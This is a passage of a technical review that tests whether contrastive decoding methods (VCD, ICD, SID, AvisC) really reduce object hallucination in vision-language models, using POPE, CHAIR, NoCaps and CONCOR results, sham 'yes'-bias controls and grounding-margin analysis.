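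(The corresponding figures for SID's contrast pass on MSCOCO random contain an error. A model that says "yes" to 23.6% of a balanced set can be right on at most 73.6% of it, yet the table gives 79.0%.)

Yin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a counting question. Asked how many uncut fruits were in a picture, LLaVA-1.5 7B wrongly answered four. With 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise added to the picture, it answered three, two and zero. With VCD, it still answered four. Yin and colleagues argue that the noise only hides parts of the image, and that the model originally erred because it did not connect the word "uncut" to what the picture shows, which subtracting patterns learned from text would not fix.

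This is one example, and Leng and colleagues had evidence for the opposite view. In their counts, models hallucinated common objects more often when the images had added noise. The type of question may explain the conflict. A model asked the colour of a banana it can't detect still has to name a colour, so it falls back on "yellow", but it can answer "no" when asked whether there is a banana.

### Two sham methods that raise the score

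If a higher yes rate is enough to raise accuracy on MSCOCO, then a crude way of producing more "yes" answers should work as well as contrast. Yin and colleagues built two such methods, neither of which gives the model any help with the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a threshold, tau. With only two possible answers, this amounts to saying "yes" whenever

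p(yes) > (1 − tau) / 2

A tau of 0.2, for example, lowers the bar for "yes" from 50% to 40%. Yin and colleagues don't state the value they used.

The table gives accuracy on MSCOCO under greedy decoding, with the yes rate in brackets.

| Model and version | Greedy | VCD | SID | Yes prompt | Forced yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, random | 87.1 (39.2) | 88.6 (46.4) | 87.9 (42.4) | 87.6 (40.2) | 89.6 (44.2) |
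| LLaVA-1.5 7B, popular | 85.8 (40.4) | 86.2 (48.8) | 85.1 (45.1) | 86.2 (41.6) | 87.3 (46.5) |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, adversarial | 83.6 (42.6) | 81.9 (53.1) | 82.3 (47.9) | 83.7 (44.0) | 83.6 (50.1) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, random | 86.7 (38.7) | 89.2 (44.4) | 87.2 (42.5) | 90.2 (45.7) | 90.0 (48.8) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, popular | 86.0 (39.4) | 87.3 (46.3) | 85.1 (44.6) | 88.4 (47.5) | 88.6 (50.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, adversarial | 84.3 (41.0) | 83.8 (49.7) | 82.9 (46.9) | 84.5 (51.3) | 83.9 (54.9) |
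| Qwen-VL 7B, random | 85.9 (37.8) | 87.7 (40.6) | 86.5 (39.9) | 87.3 (41.5) | 88.2 (43.8) |
| Qwen-VL 7B, popular | 85.6 (38.2) | 87.1 (41.2) | 85.3 (39.8) | 86.8 (42.3) | 87.4 (44.8) |
| Qwen-VL 7B, adversarial | 84.0 (39.7) | 84.5 (43.7) | 83.2 (42.5) | 84.1 (45.2) | 84.8 (48.4) |

The forced yes beat VCD in all nine rows, though by only 0.1 points in one of them, and the prompt beat SID in eight. On A-OKVQA and GQA, where the models' yes rates were already higher, the sham methods mostly made results worse, as VCD did, and sometimes by more. On GQA adversarial, the forced yes lowered the 7B model's score from 80.9% to 76.4%, compared with 78.0% for VCD. On A-OKVQA adversarial, the prompt lowered the 13B model's score from 80.3% to 74.7% and raised its yes rate to 66.8%.

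These results show that a gain as large as VCD's on MSCOCO doesn't require better grounding, but not that VCD adds nothing, because the methods shift the yes rate by different amounts. It would be fairer to adjust tau until the forced yes had the same false-yes rate as VCD and then compare recall. For LLaVA-1.5 7B on the random questions, the answer is fairly clear without that step. The forced yes reached a recall of 83.8% with 4.6% false yeses, while VCD reached 85.0% with 7.8%. Qwen-VL is harder to judge. VCD raised recall from 73.7% to 78.3% and the false-yes rate only from 1.9% to 2.9%, while the forced yes raised them to 82.0% and 5.6%. A smaller tau might have matched VCD or fallen short of it. Bendre and colleagues later ran a finer version of this control, adding a single constant to the lead of "yes" on every question. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the best constant beat all three contrastive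 methods.

### Sampling: what the cut-off achieves alone

The original papers mostly compared these methods with sampling, where the plausibility cut-off can itself raise the score. Yin and colleagues therefore also tested sampling with only the cut-off alongside each method. Their main test used GQA because the LLaVA models' yes rates there were close enough to 50% that a push towards "yes" should help little. The last column shows their greedy decoding results, which for GQA cover only the LLaVA models.

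| Model and version | Direct sampling | Cut-off only | VCD | SID | ICD | Greedy, no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, random | 83.8% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 84.9% | 85.2% | 89.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, popular | 77.3% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, adversarial | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 75.8% | 80.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, random | 84.6% | 86.1% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 89.5% |
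| LLaVA-1.5 13B, popular | 80.6% | 81.8% | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.5% | 86.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, adversarial | 78.2% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 79.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen-VL 7B, random | 81.5% | 83.0% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 82.5% | – |
| Qwen-VL 7B, popular | 76.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 77.5% | – |
| Qwen-VL 7B, adversarial | 76.4% | 77.9% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 76.8% | – |

ICD scored below cut-off-only sampling in all nine rows, and SID scored above cut-off-only sampling in only one. In nearly every case on GQA, the cut-off alone improved on direct sampling at least as much as ICD or SID did, without a second pass.

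VCD beat cut-off-only sampling in all nine rows, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. On GQA, the cut-off alone gained an average of 1.4 points over direct sampling and VCD gained 2.0, so the cut-off accounts for about 70% of VCD's gain. Yin and colleagues write that it accounts for "nearly all" of the gain. They also put the cut-off's gain at approximately 2.5%, but it was 1.2 to 1.6 points in their GQA table and 0.9 to 1.9 points on the other two collections.

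They report no spread between runs. In Leng and colleagues' five runs of LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, the standard deviation was between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so a lead of 0.1 is not evidence of a difference by itself, while a lead of 1.2 is probably real. VCD's results on the other collections are mixed. With the 7B model, it beat cut-off-only sampling by 2.4 points on MSCOCO random but trailed it on all three versions of A-OKVQA.

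VCD's lead comes at least partly from answering "yes" more often. On GQA random with the 7B model, direct sampling accepted 11.8% of the absent objects. The cut-off reduced this false-yes rate to 9.7%, while VCD, which includes the same cut-off, increased it to 15.9%. VCD was still more accurate than the cut-off alone because its recall was 8.6 points higher. Its false-yes rate was higher than that of cut-off-only sampling in all 21 sampling comparisons across the three collections. A lower effective temperature may also have contributed to VCD's accuracy, but Yin and colleagues didn't test the cut-off together with a reduced temperature, so their data can't separate that effect from the shift towards "yes".

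For LLaVA-1.5 7B on MSCOCO and A-OKVQA, the paper's accuracy, F1 and yes rate are identical for ICD and cut-off-only sampling in all six versions. ICD did change some answers under greedy decoding, so a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. The GQA rows don't have this problem.

### How far the cut-off goes towards greedy decoding

Sampling with the cut-off still scores well below greedy decoding, as the last column of the table shows, although Yin and colleagues describe the cut-off as reducing sampling to greedy decoding. On GQA adversarial, the 7B model scored 75.1% with direct sampling, 76.3% with the cut-off and 80.9% with greedy decoding, so the cut-off closed 1.2 points of the 5.8-point gap. For the two LLaVA models on all nine sets, it closed between a fifth and just over half of the gap.

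The cell phone example makes the cut-off look more effective than it is. The 8.8% probability of "Yes" is just below the 9.1% boundary for a beta of 0.1. The cut-off can raise the expected score on a question by at most the probability it removes, so this example shows nearly the largest possible benefit. The remaining gap comes from questions where the model is less sure, which a cut-off at 0.1 does not affect.

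Yin and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 7B with VCD and sampling closely match those Leng and colleagues originally reported. On GQA random, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.6% in Yin and colleagues' tests and from 83.7% to 86.7% in Leng and colleagues'. Both VCD scores are below the 89.4% for greedy decoding without contrast. VCD with sampling beat plain greedy decoding on three of the 18 question sets that allow the comparison, and all three were from MSCOCO.

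Leng and colleagues reported their largest gain, 5.8 points, for Qwen-VL on GQA popular, where accuracy rose from 76.0% to 81.8%. Yin and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.4 points on the same questions, and 1.3 points with the cut-off alone. They used the chat version of the model, which may account for some of the difference between the two studies.

InstructBLIP, which Yin and colleagues didn't test, behaved differently in the original experiments. On MSCOCO random, VCD left its recall at 79% but raised precision from 81.7% to 88.6%. The false-yes rate therefore fell from 17.8% to 10.3%, so the model hallucinated less than with direct sampling. It is doubtful that the contrast caused this improvement, because VCD's average over the three MSCOCO versions was 81.9%, while Li, Shi and colleagues measured 84.4% for InstructBLIP with greedy decoding.

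The phrase "entirely unrelated" is therefore too strong for the experimental evidence. There is good evidence that VCD doesn't make LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL accept fewer absent objects on POPE, since they accepted more with VCD in every comparison with greedy decoding or cut-off-only sampling. But the cut-off and greedy decoding don't account for all of VCD's accuracy gains, and higher recall has some value if a user minds missed objects as much as invented ones.

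### Results on other benchmarks

Yin and colleagues repeated both comparisons on four more benchmarks. They split MME into its perception and cognition tasks. NoCaps tests captions of images with unfamiliar objects, and LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions about 24 varied images. Lower scores are better in the two CHAIR columns, and higher scores are better in the rest.

| Decoding | MME perception | MME cognition | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | NoCaps | LLaVA-Bench |
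|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1475.1 | 349.6 | 21.6% | 7.2% | 83.8 | 65.7 |
| Greedy with VCD | 1389.9 | 294.6 | 25.4% | 8.1% | 81.2 | 64.6 |
| Greedy with SID | 1396.4 | 304.1 | 24.9% | 7.5% | 81.9 | 64.9 |
| Direct sampling | 1282.1 | 286.7 | 23.2% | 7.7% | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Cut-off only | 1392.4 | 302.6 | 22.4% | 7.4% | 83.1 | 65.3 |
| Sampling with VCD | 1361.7 | 278.6 | 25.8% | 8.3% | 80.9 | 64.2 |
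| Sampling with SID | 1364.6 | 284.1 | 25.2% | 7.9% | 81.2 | 64.5 |

Plain greedy decoding had the best score in every column. On the perception tasks, VCD gained 80 points over direct sampling but lost 85 points against a greedy baseline. Among the sampling methods, the cut-off without contrast scored best in every column. VCD and SID both include the cut-off but produced more hallucination in captions than direct sampling, so here the contrast more than cancelled the cut-off's benefit.

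This is stronger evidence against the two methods than the POPE results, but Yin and colleagues give fewer details about it. They don't name the model or give the values of alpha and beta. They also don't report how much the scores varied between runs, although Leng and colleagues' totals on MME's hallucination tasks varied by about 33 points between runs with LLaVA-1.5. The CHAIR-S of 21.6% for greedy decoding is less than half the figure Li, Shi and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5, which suggests shorter captions or a different model. Yin and colleagues attribute the losses on MME to the model's answers having no initial bias towards "no", but they give no yes rates to support this.

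### Responses from other researchers

The designers of VCD, ICD and SID don't appear to have published a reply. Researchers working on newer methods have mostly accepted the criticism and tried to show that it doesn't apply to their own. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) cites the finding about POPE and separates the effect of the image from that of the instruction, so that contrast can also support a justified refusal to answer. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) uses greedy decoding to rerun every method in its comparison on LLaVA-1.5, to rule out an advantage from sampling, and reports that its own method still leads on POPE and CHAIR.

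A greedy baseline removes the randomness of sampling but doesn't account for the shift towards "yes". *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) uses a greedy baseline and also reports a "yes-ratio gap", which measures how unbalanced the answers are. Reporting this gap is more informative than reporting accuracy alone, but the forced "yes" would also have narrowed it on MSCOCO. Separate error rates for present and absent objects are harder to improve by accident, and Chen and colleagues report them for VCD, ICD, SID and AvisC in CONCOR.

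*BTS* (2026) provides the most direct retest, using LLaVA-1.5 7B and 2,400 questions for each version of POPE. Greedy decoding without contrast scored 88.2%, 86.3% and 83.6% on the random, popular and adversarial questions, higher than the 87.7%, 85.4% and 80.9% that Leng and colleagues published for VCD with sampling. Adding a noised-image contrast to greedy decoding made it significantly worse on the popular and adversarial questions. On the adversarial questions, changes from "no" to "yes" outnumbered changes from "yes" to "no" by three to one. The noise level differed from the one Leng and colleagues used for POPE, so this isn't an exact replication of VCD.

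*BTS* also tried a contrast pass with no image. This raised accuracy on the three versions by 0.25, 0.63 and 0.92 points, or about 6, 15 and 22 questions. The gains are small, but they are measured against greedy decoding, so neither the cut-off nor a lower temperature can have produced them. The input to the contrast pass may therefore matter after all, and a noised image may be a poor choice for questions about whether an object is present.

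## Contrastive decoding in image captioning: greedy, cut-off-only and noise controls

Pushing a model's answers towards "yes" can raise its POPE score, but captions have no yes/no balance to correct. Sampling also has far more chances to go wrong in a caption, because LLaVA-1.5 writes about 120 tokens when asked to describe an image in detail, while a POPE answer depends on one token.

In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues set out to reproduce Yin and colleagues' findings on the yes rate and the cut-off, and extended the work to captions. They tested VCD, ICD and SID on LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and a newer open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though not every test included every method and model. Their POPE results agree closely with the earlier ones. Over 27 question sets, the cut-off alone gained an average of 1.4 points over direct sampling, 69% of VCD's gain.

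### Cut-off-only sampling, step by step

The control keeps the filter that contrastive methods use and leaves out the second pass. For each new token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model once on the original image, the prompt and the text so far.
2. It multiplies the probability of the top token by beta.
3. It sets the logit of every token below that value to minus infinity, so the softmax gives it a probability of zero.
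4. It draws one token at random from the rest, in proportion to their probabilities, and adds it to the text.

A plausibility cut-off can make a hallucination more likely, as shown by one step that Bendre and colleagues logged from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The image shows four giraffes in a zoo enclosure, and the caption goes on to mention a bear that isn't there. At that step, "bear" had a logit of 19.08, "dog" 17.55 and "animal" 16.36. With beta at 0.2, the cut-off keeps tokens within 1.61 (ln 5) of the top logit, so only "bear" and "dog" pass. Direct sampling would have chosen "bear" at most 70% of the time. Cut-off-only sampling chooses it 82% of the time, because the filter removes alternatives to the top token even when the top token is wrong.

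VCD would not have helped. The noised image lowered the logits of "bear", "dog" and "animal" by similar amounts, between 3.3 and 3.6, so subtraction raised all three together. With contrast and cut-off, the probability of "bear" is 84%. In another logged step, the model invented cars outside a barn, and the noised image lowered the logit of "cars" by 6.1. The original image must have contributed to both mistakes, since adding noise lowered the logits of the wrong words. VCD subtracts habits learned from text, so it does not correct an object that the model misreads in the picture.

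### How close the cut-off brings text to greedy decoding

At a beta of 0, the cut-off removes nothing and the method is direct sampling. At a beta of 1, only the top token survives and the method should equal greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues tested 14 values between 0 and 1 on the 60 questions of LLaVA-Bench and used Jaccard similarity to compare each answer with the greedy answer. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. It ignores word order and repetition.

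| Beta | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.337 | 0.371 |
| 0.1 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| 0.2 | 0.399 | 0.476 |
| 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.522 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.968 | 0.779 |

Similarity to greedy text rises with beta. For LLaVA, similarity to a directly sampled answer barely changes, staying near 0.31 at beta values from 0.075 to 0.3. The rise also appears when comparing pairs of adjacent tokens or leaving out common words such as "the". A stricter cut-off therefore moves the text towards greedy decoding in particular.

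But the usual beta of 0.1 moves the text only about a tenth of the distance between the two ends of the sweep for LLaVA, and about a seventh for Qwen. Even at 0.5, LLaVA's text has moved only about a quarter of the way. Yin and colleagues describe the cut-off as turning sampling into a mostly greedy search, which fits the high end of the range much better than the settings that contrastive methods use.

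The last row should read 1 for both models, and rounding may explain why it doesn't. Qwen ran in a number format that stores logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so two tokens can tie for the highest logit, and a cut-off at 1 keeps both. A single different token can change the rest of an answer. LLaVA's format is eight times finer, which would make ties rarer.

In the sweep, with a beta of 0.1, VCD's similarity to greedy text was 0.398 for LLaVA and 0.431 for Qwen, almost the same as for the cut-off alone. This suggests that the contrast did not act like a much lower temperature here, since that should have made VCD's answers noticeably closer to the greedy ones.

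### Hallucinated objects in sampled captions

The sweep measures wording rather than hallucination, so Yin and colleagues' caption results, in which the cut-off alone lowered CHAIR-S, are more direct evidence that the cut-off reduces hallucination. Huo and colleagues ran the opposite control on LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping the contrast and removing the cut-off. Each figure is the average of three sampling runs.

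| Method | CHAIR-S with cut-off | CHAIR-S without cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | – | 51.3% |
| VCD | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| ICD | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| SID | 45.0% | 46.5% |

Without the cut-off, VCD and ICD lost their whole advantage over direct sampling, while SID kept 4.8 of its 6.3 points. Most of SID's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the cut-off, but it may come from reduced randomness, because a contrast can lower the effective temperature on its own. Huo and colleagues report neither a temperature sweep nor cut-off-only sampling in this comparison, so the source of the 4.8 points is unclear.

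CHAIR covers only 80 types of object. It counts the bear in the giraffe caption, but it would not have counted invented trees, and it does not measure wrong colours, actions or positions. A method could reduce or increase those errors without changing the score.

### Contrast under greedy decoding

Bendre and colleagues ran VCD and SID with greedy decoding on 500 MSCOCO images, which removes the advantage that the cut-off has over direct sampling. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S rose from 50.0% to 55.0% with VCD and 54.2% with SID. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it rose from 30.8% to 36.4% with VCD and 38.4% with SID.

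They conclude that neither method reduces hallucination by a detectable amount, because the confidence intervals overlap with those for greedy decoding. For Qwen, the data support the stronger conclusion that SID made the captions worse. Two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant, and the 7.6-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors if the runs count as separate samples. All the methods described the same images, so a paired test would probably be even more sensitive.

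This version of SID differed from the original. Bendre and colleagues, following the settings of Yin and colleagues, kept a random eighth of the image tokens (72 of 576 for LLaVA), drawn once per image, whereas Huo and colleagues select the tokens that receive the least attention. A poor result for the random version is therefore weak evidence about whether selecting tokens by attention works.

LLaVA's NoCaps score, which measures similarity to human captions, also fell, from 106.5 to 85.0 with VCD and 88.8 with SID. Yin and colleagues had found losses of only two or three points on NoCaps. LLaVA-Bench scores changed little, with 62.1 for greedy decoding, 61.9 for VCD and 63.4 for SID. A single model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded those answers, and with only 60 questions, SID's 1.3-point gain over greedy decoding is weak evidence that it helps.

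*BTS* reached a similar result on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Every contrastive method it tested had a higher CHAIR-S than greedy decoding, though none of the differences was significant. The contrast pass with no image, which had slightly improved POPE accuracy, raised CHAIR-I, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.7 points. It also shortened captions from 84 to 70 words, although shorter captions normally contain fewer errors. A gated version, which applies the contrast only at some steps, restored most of the length and mentioned 80.2% of the objects present, compared with 79.1% for greedy decoding, but its CHAIR-I was still higher.

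### Replacing the contrast pass with noise

If the contrast pass identifies hallucinations, replacing its adjustments with random numbers of the same size should give worse results. Bendre and colleagues first measured how much contrast adjusts each token's logit. At a contrast strength of 1, the adjustment is the original logit minus the contrast logit. They recorded it whenever one of the model's ten most probable tokens belonged to an object word, and separated objects in the image from hallucinated ones.

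On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD raised the logits of real objects by an average of 0.13 and those of hallucinated objects by 0.16, while SID raised them by 0.22 and 0.11 respectively. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VCD lowered the logits of real objects by an average of 0.98 and those of hallucinated objects by 0.43. Chen and colleagues' account of the formula implies that raising both logits can still help if the correct token gains more. By this measure, VCD's average changes favoured hallucinated objects on both models, while SID's favoured real objects on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

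The gap looks wider among words that reached the caption, where VCD on LLaVA raised hallucinated words by 0.79 and real ones by 0.26. This comparison is less informative because hallucinated words that needed a large boost to reach first place appear in the caption only if they got one. A fairer measure is how much the contrast changes real objects' share of the probability assigned to object words in the top five. Bendre and colleagues calculated this at steps where the most probable token was an object word. For LLaVA, VCD and SID each changed the share by less than 0.1 points. For Qwen, VCD lowered it by 0.75 points and SID by 0.53, both small but statistically significant losses.

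The noise control replaced the contrast pass with Gaussian noise added to the original logits of object tokens. The noise had the same average and spread as VCD's measured adjustment. The control then applied the cut-off and decoded greedily.

The effect of the noise control depends on how the program draws the noise. Adding the same value to every token's logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The control would then be the same as ordinary greedy decoding or, with sampling, cut-off-only sampling. Bendre and colleagues describe adding independent noise to each object token's logit, so their control can change which object ranks first.

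| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B: CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50.0% | 13.9% | 30.8% | 7.7% |
| Greedy with VCD | 55.0% | 15.6% | 36.4% | 10.5% |
| Greedy with SID | 54.2% | 15.1% | 38.4% | 10.5% |
| Greedy with noise | 52.4% | 14.8% | 30.8% | 8.2% |

The noise control scored lower than VCD and SID in every column, though most of the differences are within the margin of error. Its scores come from one run per model because Bendre and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat it with other random seeds.

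Sampling at a given temperature is mathematically the same as adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every logit and taking the top token. The noise control for LLaVA had a standard deviation of 0.85, which matches the noise in sampling at a temperature of about 0.66. The control therefore resembles a mild form of cut-off sampling that affects only object words, and it should score a little above greedy decoding, as it did for LLaVA. The comparison shows that the second pass, which doubles the computation, helped these models no more than random numbers did, but it is not a reason to use noise.

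The comparison is harder to interpret on Qwen because the noise there lowered object tokens by an average of 0.85, which may have led the model to name fewer objects and so make fewer mistakes. Bendre and colleagues don't report how many objects each method named.

The logged steps also suggest that the greedy runs may have applied the cut-off to the wrong scores. In the giraffe example, the log marks "animal" as kept although its original logit, 16.36, was below the cut-off of 17.47. In the barn example, it marks "vehicles" as kept with a logit of 19.36 and a cut-off of 19.84. Both marks would make sense if the program compared the cut-off with the scores after contrast, which were 19.66 and 25.55. Leng and colleagues defined the filter on the original probabilities so that contrast could not promote a token to which the model had given a low probability. A filter on the final scores can't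 change which token ranks first, so greedy decoding would in effect have run without a cut-off. If the runs used this filter, and the error isn't only in the log, the lack of a working cut-off may account for some of the damage from VCD and SID.

### Whether the correction depends on the hallucination

It is hard to trace a mistake in a caption to a single decision, so Bendre and colleagues returned to yes/no questions to examine how VCD acts inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They analysed no other method or model. Of the 9,000 MSCOCO questions in POPE, they kept the 3,710 that the model answered with "yes". The object was present in 3,453 of these, and the model had hallucinated it in the other 257.

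A useful correction should push hallucinated "yes" answers towards "no" more than correct ones. Bendre and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated "yes" gets a stronger push towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct "yes". An AUC of 1 means every hallucinated "yes" gets a stronger push than every correct one, and 0.5 means the correction does no better than chance.

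VCD scored 0.52 at the model's output, with a confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55, which includes chance. It moved 96.5% of the 257 hallucinated answers further towards "yes", so it could have corrected at most nine. Raising alpha wouldn't help, because it would make each shift larger without changing its direction.

To check whether a useful signal appeared earlier and then faded, they applied the model's output stage to each of its 33 internal layers, a technique DoLa also uses. VCD's score stayed between 0.40 and 0.60 at every layer. The model's internal activations did hold the relevant information, however, since a simple classifier trained on them could tell correct from hallucinated "yes" answers with an AUC of at least 0.95 from layer 8 onwards. That figure may be somewhat too high, because POPE repeats essentially the same questions about present objects in all three versions, so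 the same question could appear in both the classifier's training and test data.

A low score could also mean that the measure is insensitive. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial correction, which they call an oracle, that pushes towards "no" in proportion to a classifier's estimate that the object is absent. It scored 0.89 on the same test. They also mixed small amounts of it into VCD's correction and found that the test could detect an addition of 0.10 logits, less than 3% of the average size of VCD's push. This result makes the test look more sensitive than it is, because VCD started at 0.52 and the threshold for detection seems to have been only slightly higher.

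Even a score well above 0.5 wouldn't prove that the contrast pass adds new information. The model was already less sure of its answers when it hallucinated. "Yes" led "no" by an average of 1.1 logits in hallucinated answers and 3.1 in correct ones, and ranking the answers by this lead alone gives an AUC of 0.86. A contrast pass that only halved every logit would increase each lead by half, so it would also score 0.86, although it could never change a greedy answer.

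Bendre and colleagues tested VCD for this by removing the part of its correction that the original lead predicts. The score fell from 0.52 to 0.42, so the remainder slightly favoured the hallucinations.

### What a single constant can do

If VCD's shift doesn't depend on whether an answer is true or false, a constant shift should work equally well. Bendre and colleagues added the same number to the lead of "yes" over "no" on every question, and tried different values for that number.

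| Decision rule | POPE accuracy, MSCOCO |
|---|---|
| Original lead (greedy) | 85.49% |
| Lead plus the best constant, 0.84 | 86.86% |
| Lead plus VCD's average push, 1.23 | 86.48% |
| VCD | 85.04% |

A constant of 0.84 makes the model answer "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is above about 30%. This gained 1.4 points over greedy decoding, or about 123 questions, without a second pass. Bendre and colleagues chose the constant on the same questions they used to score it, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions can't have raised the score much.

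The rules in the last two rows push towards "yes" by the same amount on average, but VCD varies the push from question to question. Only that variation could reflect what is in a particular image, and it lowered the score by 1.4 points.

Yin and colleagues' forced "yes" leads to a similar conclusion. Bendre and colleagues set its threshold tau at 0.5, which lowers the probability needed for a "yes" to 25%, and counted how many "no" answers each method changed on the same questions. VCD corrected 338 missed objects and introduced 290 hallucinated ones, while the forced "yes" corrected 378 and introduced 284. Because the numbers of new hallucinations are almost equal, this is close to a matched comparison, and VCD corrected no more missed objects than a rule that makes no further use of the image.

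Both methods choose which "no" answers to change better than chance. About 20% of the model's "no" answers were wrong, so changing them at random would have been right about 20% of the time. VCD's changes were right 54% of the time, and the forced "yes" changes were right 57% of the time. The original pass already ranks the questions well enough to explain this.

Bendre and colleagues also removed two thirds of the questions about present objects, so that "yes" was correct for a quarter of the set, and then did the reverse. On GQA random, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 91.9% to 87.1% when most correct answers were "no", and raised it from 87.5% to 88.3% when most were "yes". VCD can therefore look harmful or helpful on the same images, depending on the proportion of questions about absent objects.

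Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on present and on absent objects, removes that dependence. VCD lowered LLaVA's balanced accuracy by 2.1 to 2.7 points on GQA and A-OKVQA, and raised it by 0.2 to 1.1 points on MSCOCO, where the forced "yes" raised it more. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VCD's effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.6, and the forced "yes" did better in all six comparisons.

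## Measuring the contrast itself, before any token is filtered

The experiments so far judged contrast mainly by final scores, which also depend on the sampler, the cut-off, the text written so far and the model's tendency to say "yes". In November 2026, Chen and colleagues compared the two passes more directly with CONCOR, a benchmark that gives a model a picture and five possible objects, then records each pass's logit for each option before any filtering. SID and AvisC usually favoured the true object over the false ones, which seems to contradict Bendre and colleagues' claim that the contrast carries no signal about hallucination.

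### Five options and two sets of logits

The main set has 2,000 MSCOCO images. Each question asks which of five object types is visible, and the model answers with a letter from A to E. Only one option is in the image, according to the human annotations.

To choose the wrong options, Chen and colleagues measured how often an absent object *o* appears alongside a present object *a* in the whole collection:

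co-occurrence = images with both *a* and *o* / images with *a*

One image is annotated with a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife, and the true option is "backpack". About 90% of images with a backpack also show a person, so "person" is the wrong option most strongly linked to any single object in the image. Of the remaining objects, "dining table" has the highest average co-occurrence with the four. "Zebra" almost never appears with any of them, and "sink" was chosen at random.

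Models can favour a letter whatever it stands for, so the benchmark presents each question with the options in five orders, and every object takes each letter once. An image counts as correct if the model answers at least three of the five versions correctly. Random guessing would score about 6%, and a model that always answered "A" would score zero.

The models sampled answers at temperature 1, without top-k or top-p. Every method used an alpha of 1, although AvisC originally used 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5. Of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, SID kept the 100 that received the least attention, which is closer to SID's original design than the random selection in Bendre and colleagues' tests.

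### The grounding margin

Since only differences between logits affect the softmax, what matters is the true object's lead over the false one. If a token's shift is its original logit minus its contrast logit, contrastive decoding changes this lead to

new lead = original lead + alpha × (shift of true object − shift of false object)

Chen and colleagues call the part in brackets the contrastive grounding margin. If it is positive, the contrast helps the true object. For a whole question, they subtract the average shift of the false options from the average shift of the true ones.

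Here is an example with invented logits for two of the options in the backpack picture, with alpha at 1.

| Option | Original logit | Contrast logit | Shift | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backpack | 11.5 | 2.5 | +9.0 | 20.5 |
| person | 12.0 | 4.0 | +8.0 | 20.0 |

The contrast raises the logit of the false option, "person", by 8 and that of the true option, "backpack", by 9. In a choice between these two, this margin of +1 raises the probability of "backpack" from 38% to 62%. If the contrast logit for "person" were 2.0, its shift would be +10 and the probability of "backpack" would fall from 38% to 18%. Counting how often a method raises hallucinated tokens therefore can't establish whether it helps, unless the count also covers the tokens they compete with.

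*BTS* derives when contrast changes a greedy choice. Another token must pass the cut-off, and its shift must exceed the top token's shift by more than the top token's original lead divided by alpha. In the example, "person" leads by 0.5 and "backpack" gains 1.0 on it, so the answer changes. If no other token passes the cut-off, the answer stays the same however strong the contrast is.

### Errors fixed and errors introduced

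The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on the 2,000 single-answer questions. The error counts compare each method at an alpha of 1 with ordinary sampling.

| Decoding | Average margin | Share of positive margins | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Accuracy, alpha = 1 | Accuracy, alpha = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | – | – | – | – | 71.1% | – |
| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
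| ICD | 0.393 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.279 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.254 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD's contrast favoured the false options on most questions and introduced more errors than it fixed. AvisC corrected 44% of the model's 578 errors and made only about 1% of its correct answers wrong. SID corrected half of the errors but made nearly 6% of the correct answers wrong.

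ICD's margins were nearly always positive but small, and a measurement by Bendre and colleagues suggests why they were small. ICD's contrast pass receives the undamaged image, and a classifier trained on its internal activations detected whether an object was present with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.80 for SID and 0.78 for VCD. The two passes in ICD share most of their information about the object, and subtraction cancels what they share.

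Raising alpha from 1 to 3 triples every shift without changing its direction. As the table shows, this helped ICD and AvisC, whose margins were nearly always positive, and hurt VCD. SID also got worse despite its positive average, because its harmful shifts were large, so a strong average correction is not enough to justify a stronger contrast. When SID introduced an error, the false option gained an average of 2.28 logits on the true one, compared with 0.81 for AvisC and 0.35 for ICD.

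### Whether AvisC's margin is a lower temperature

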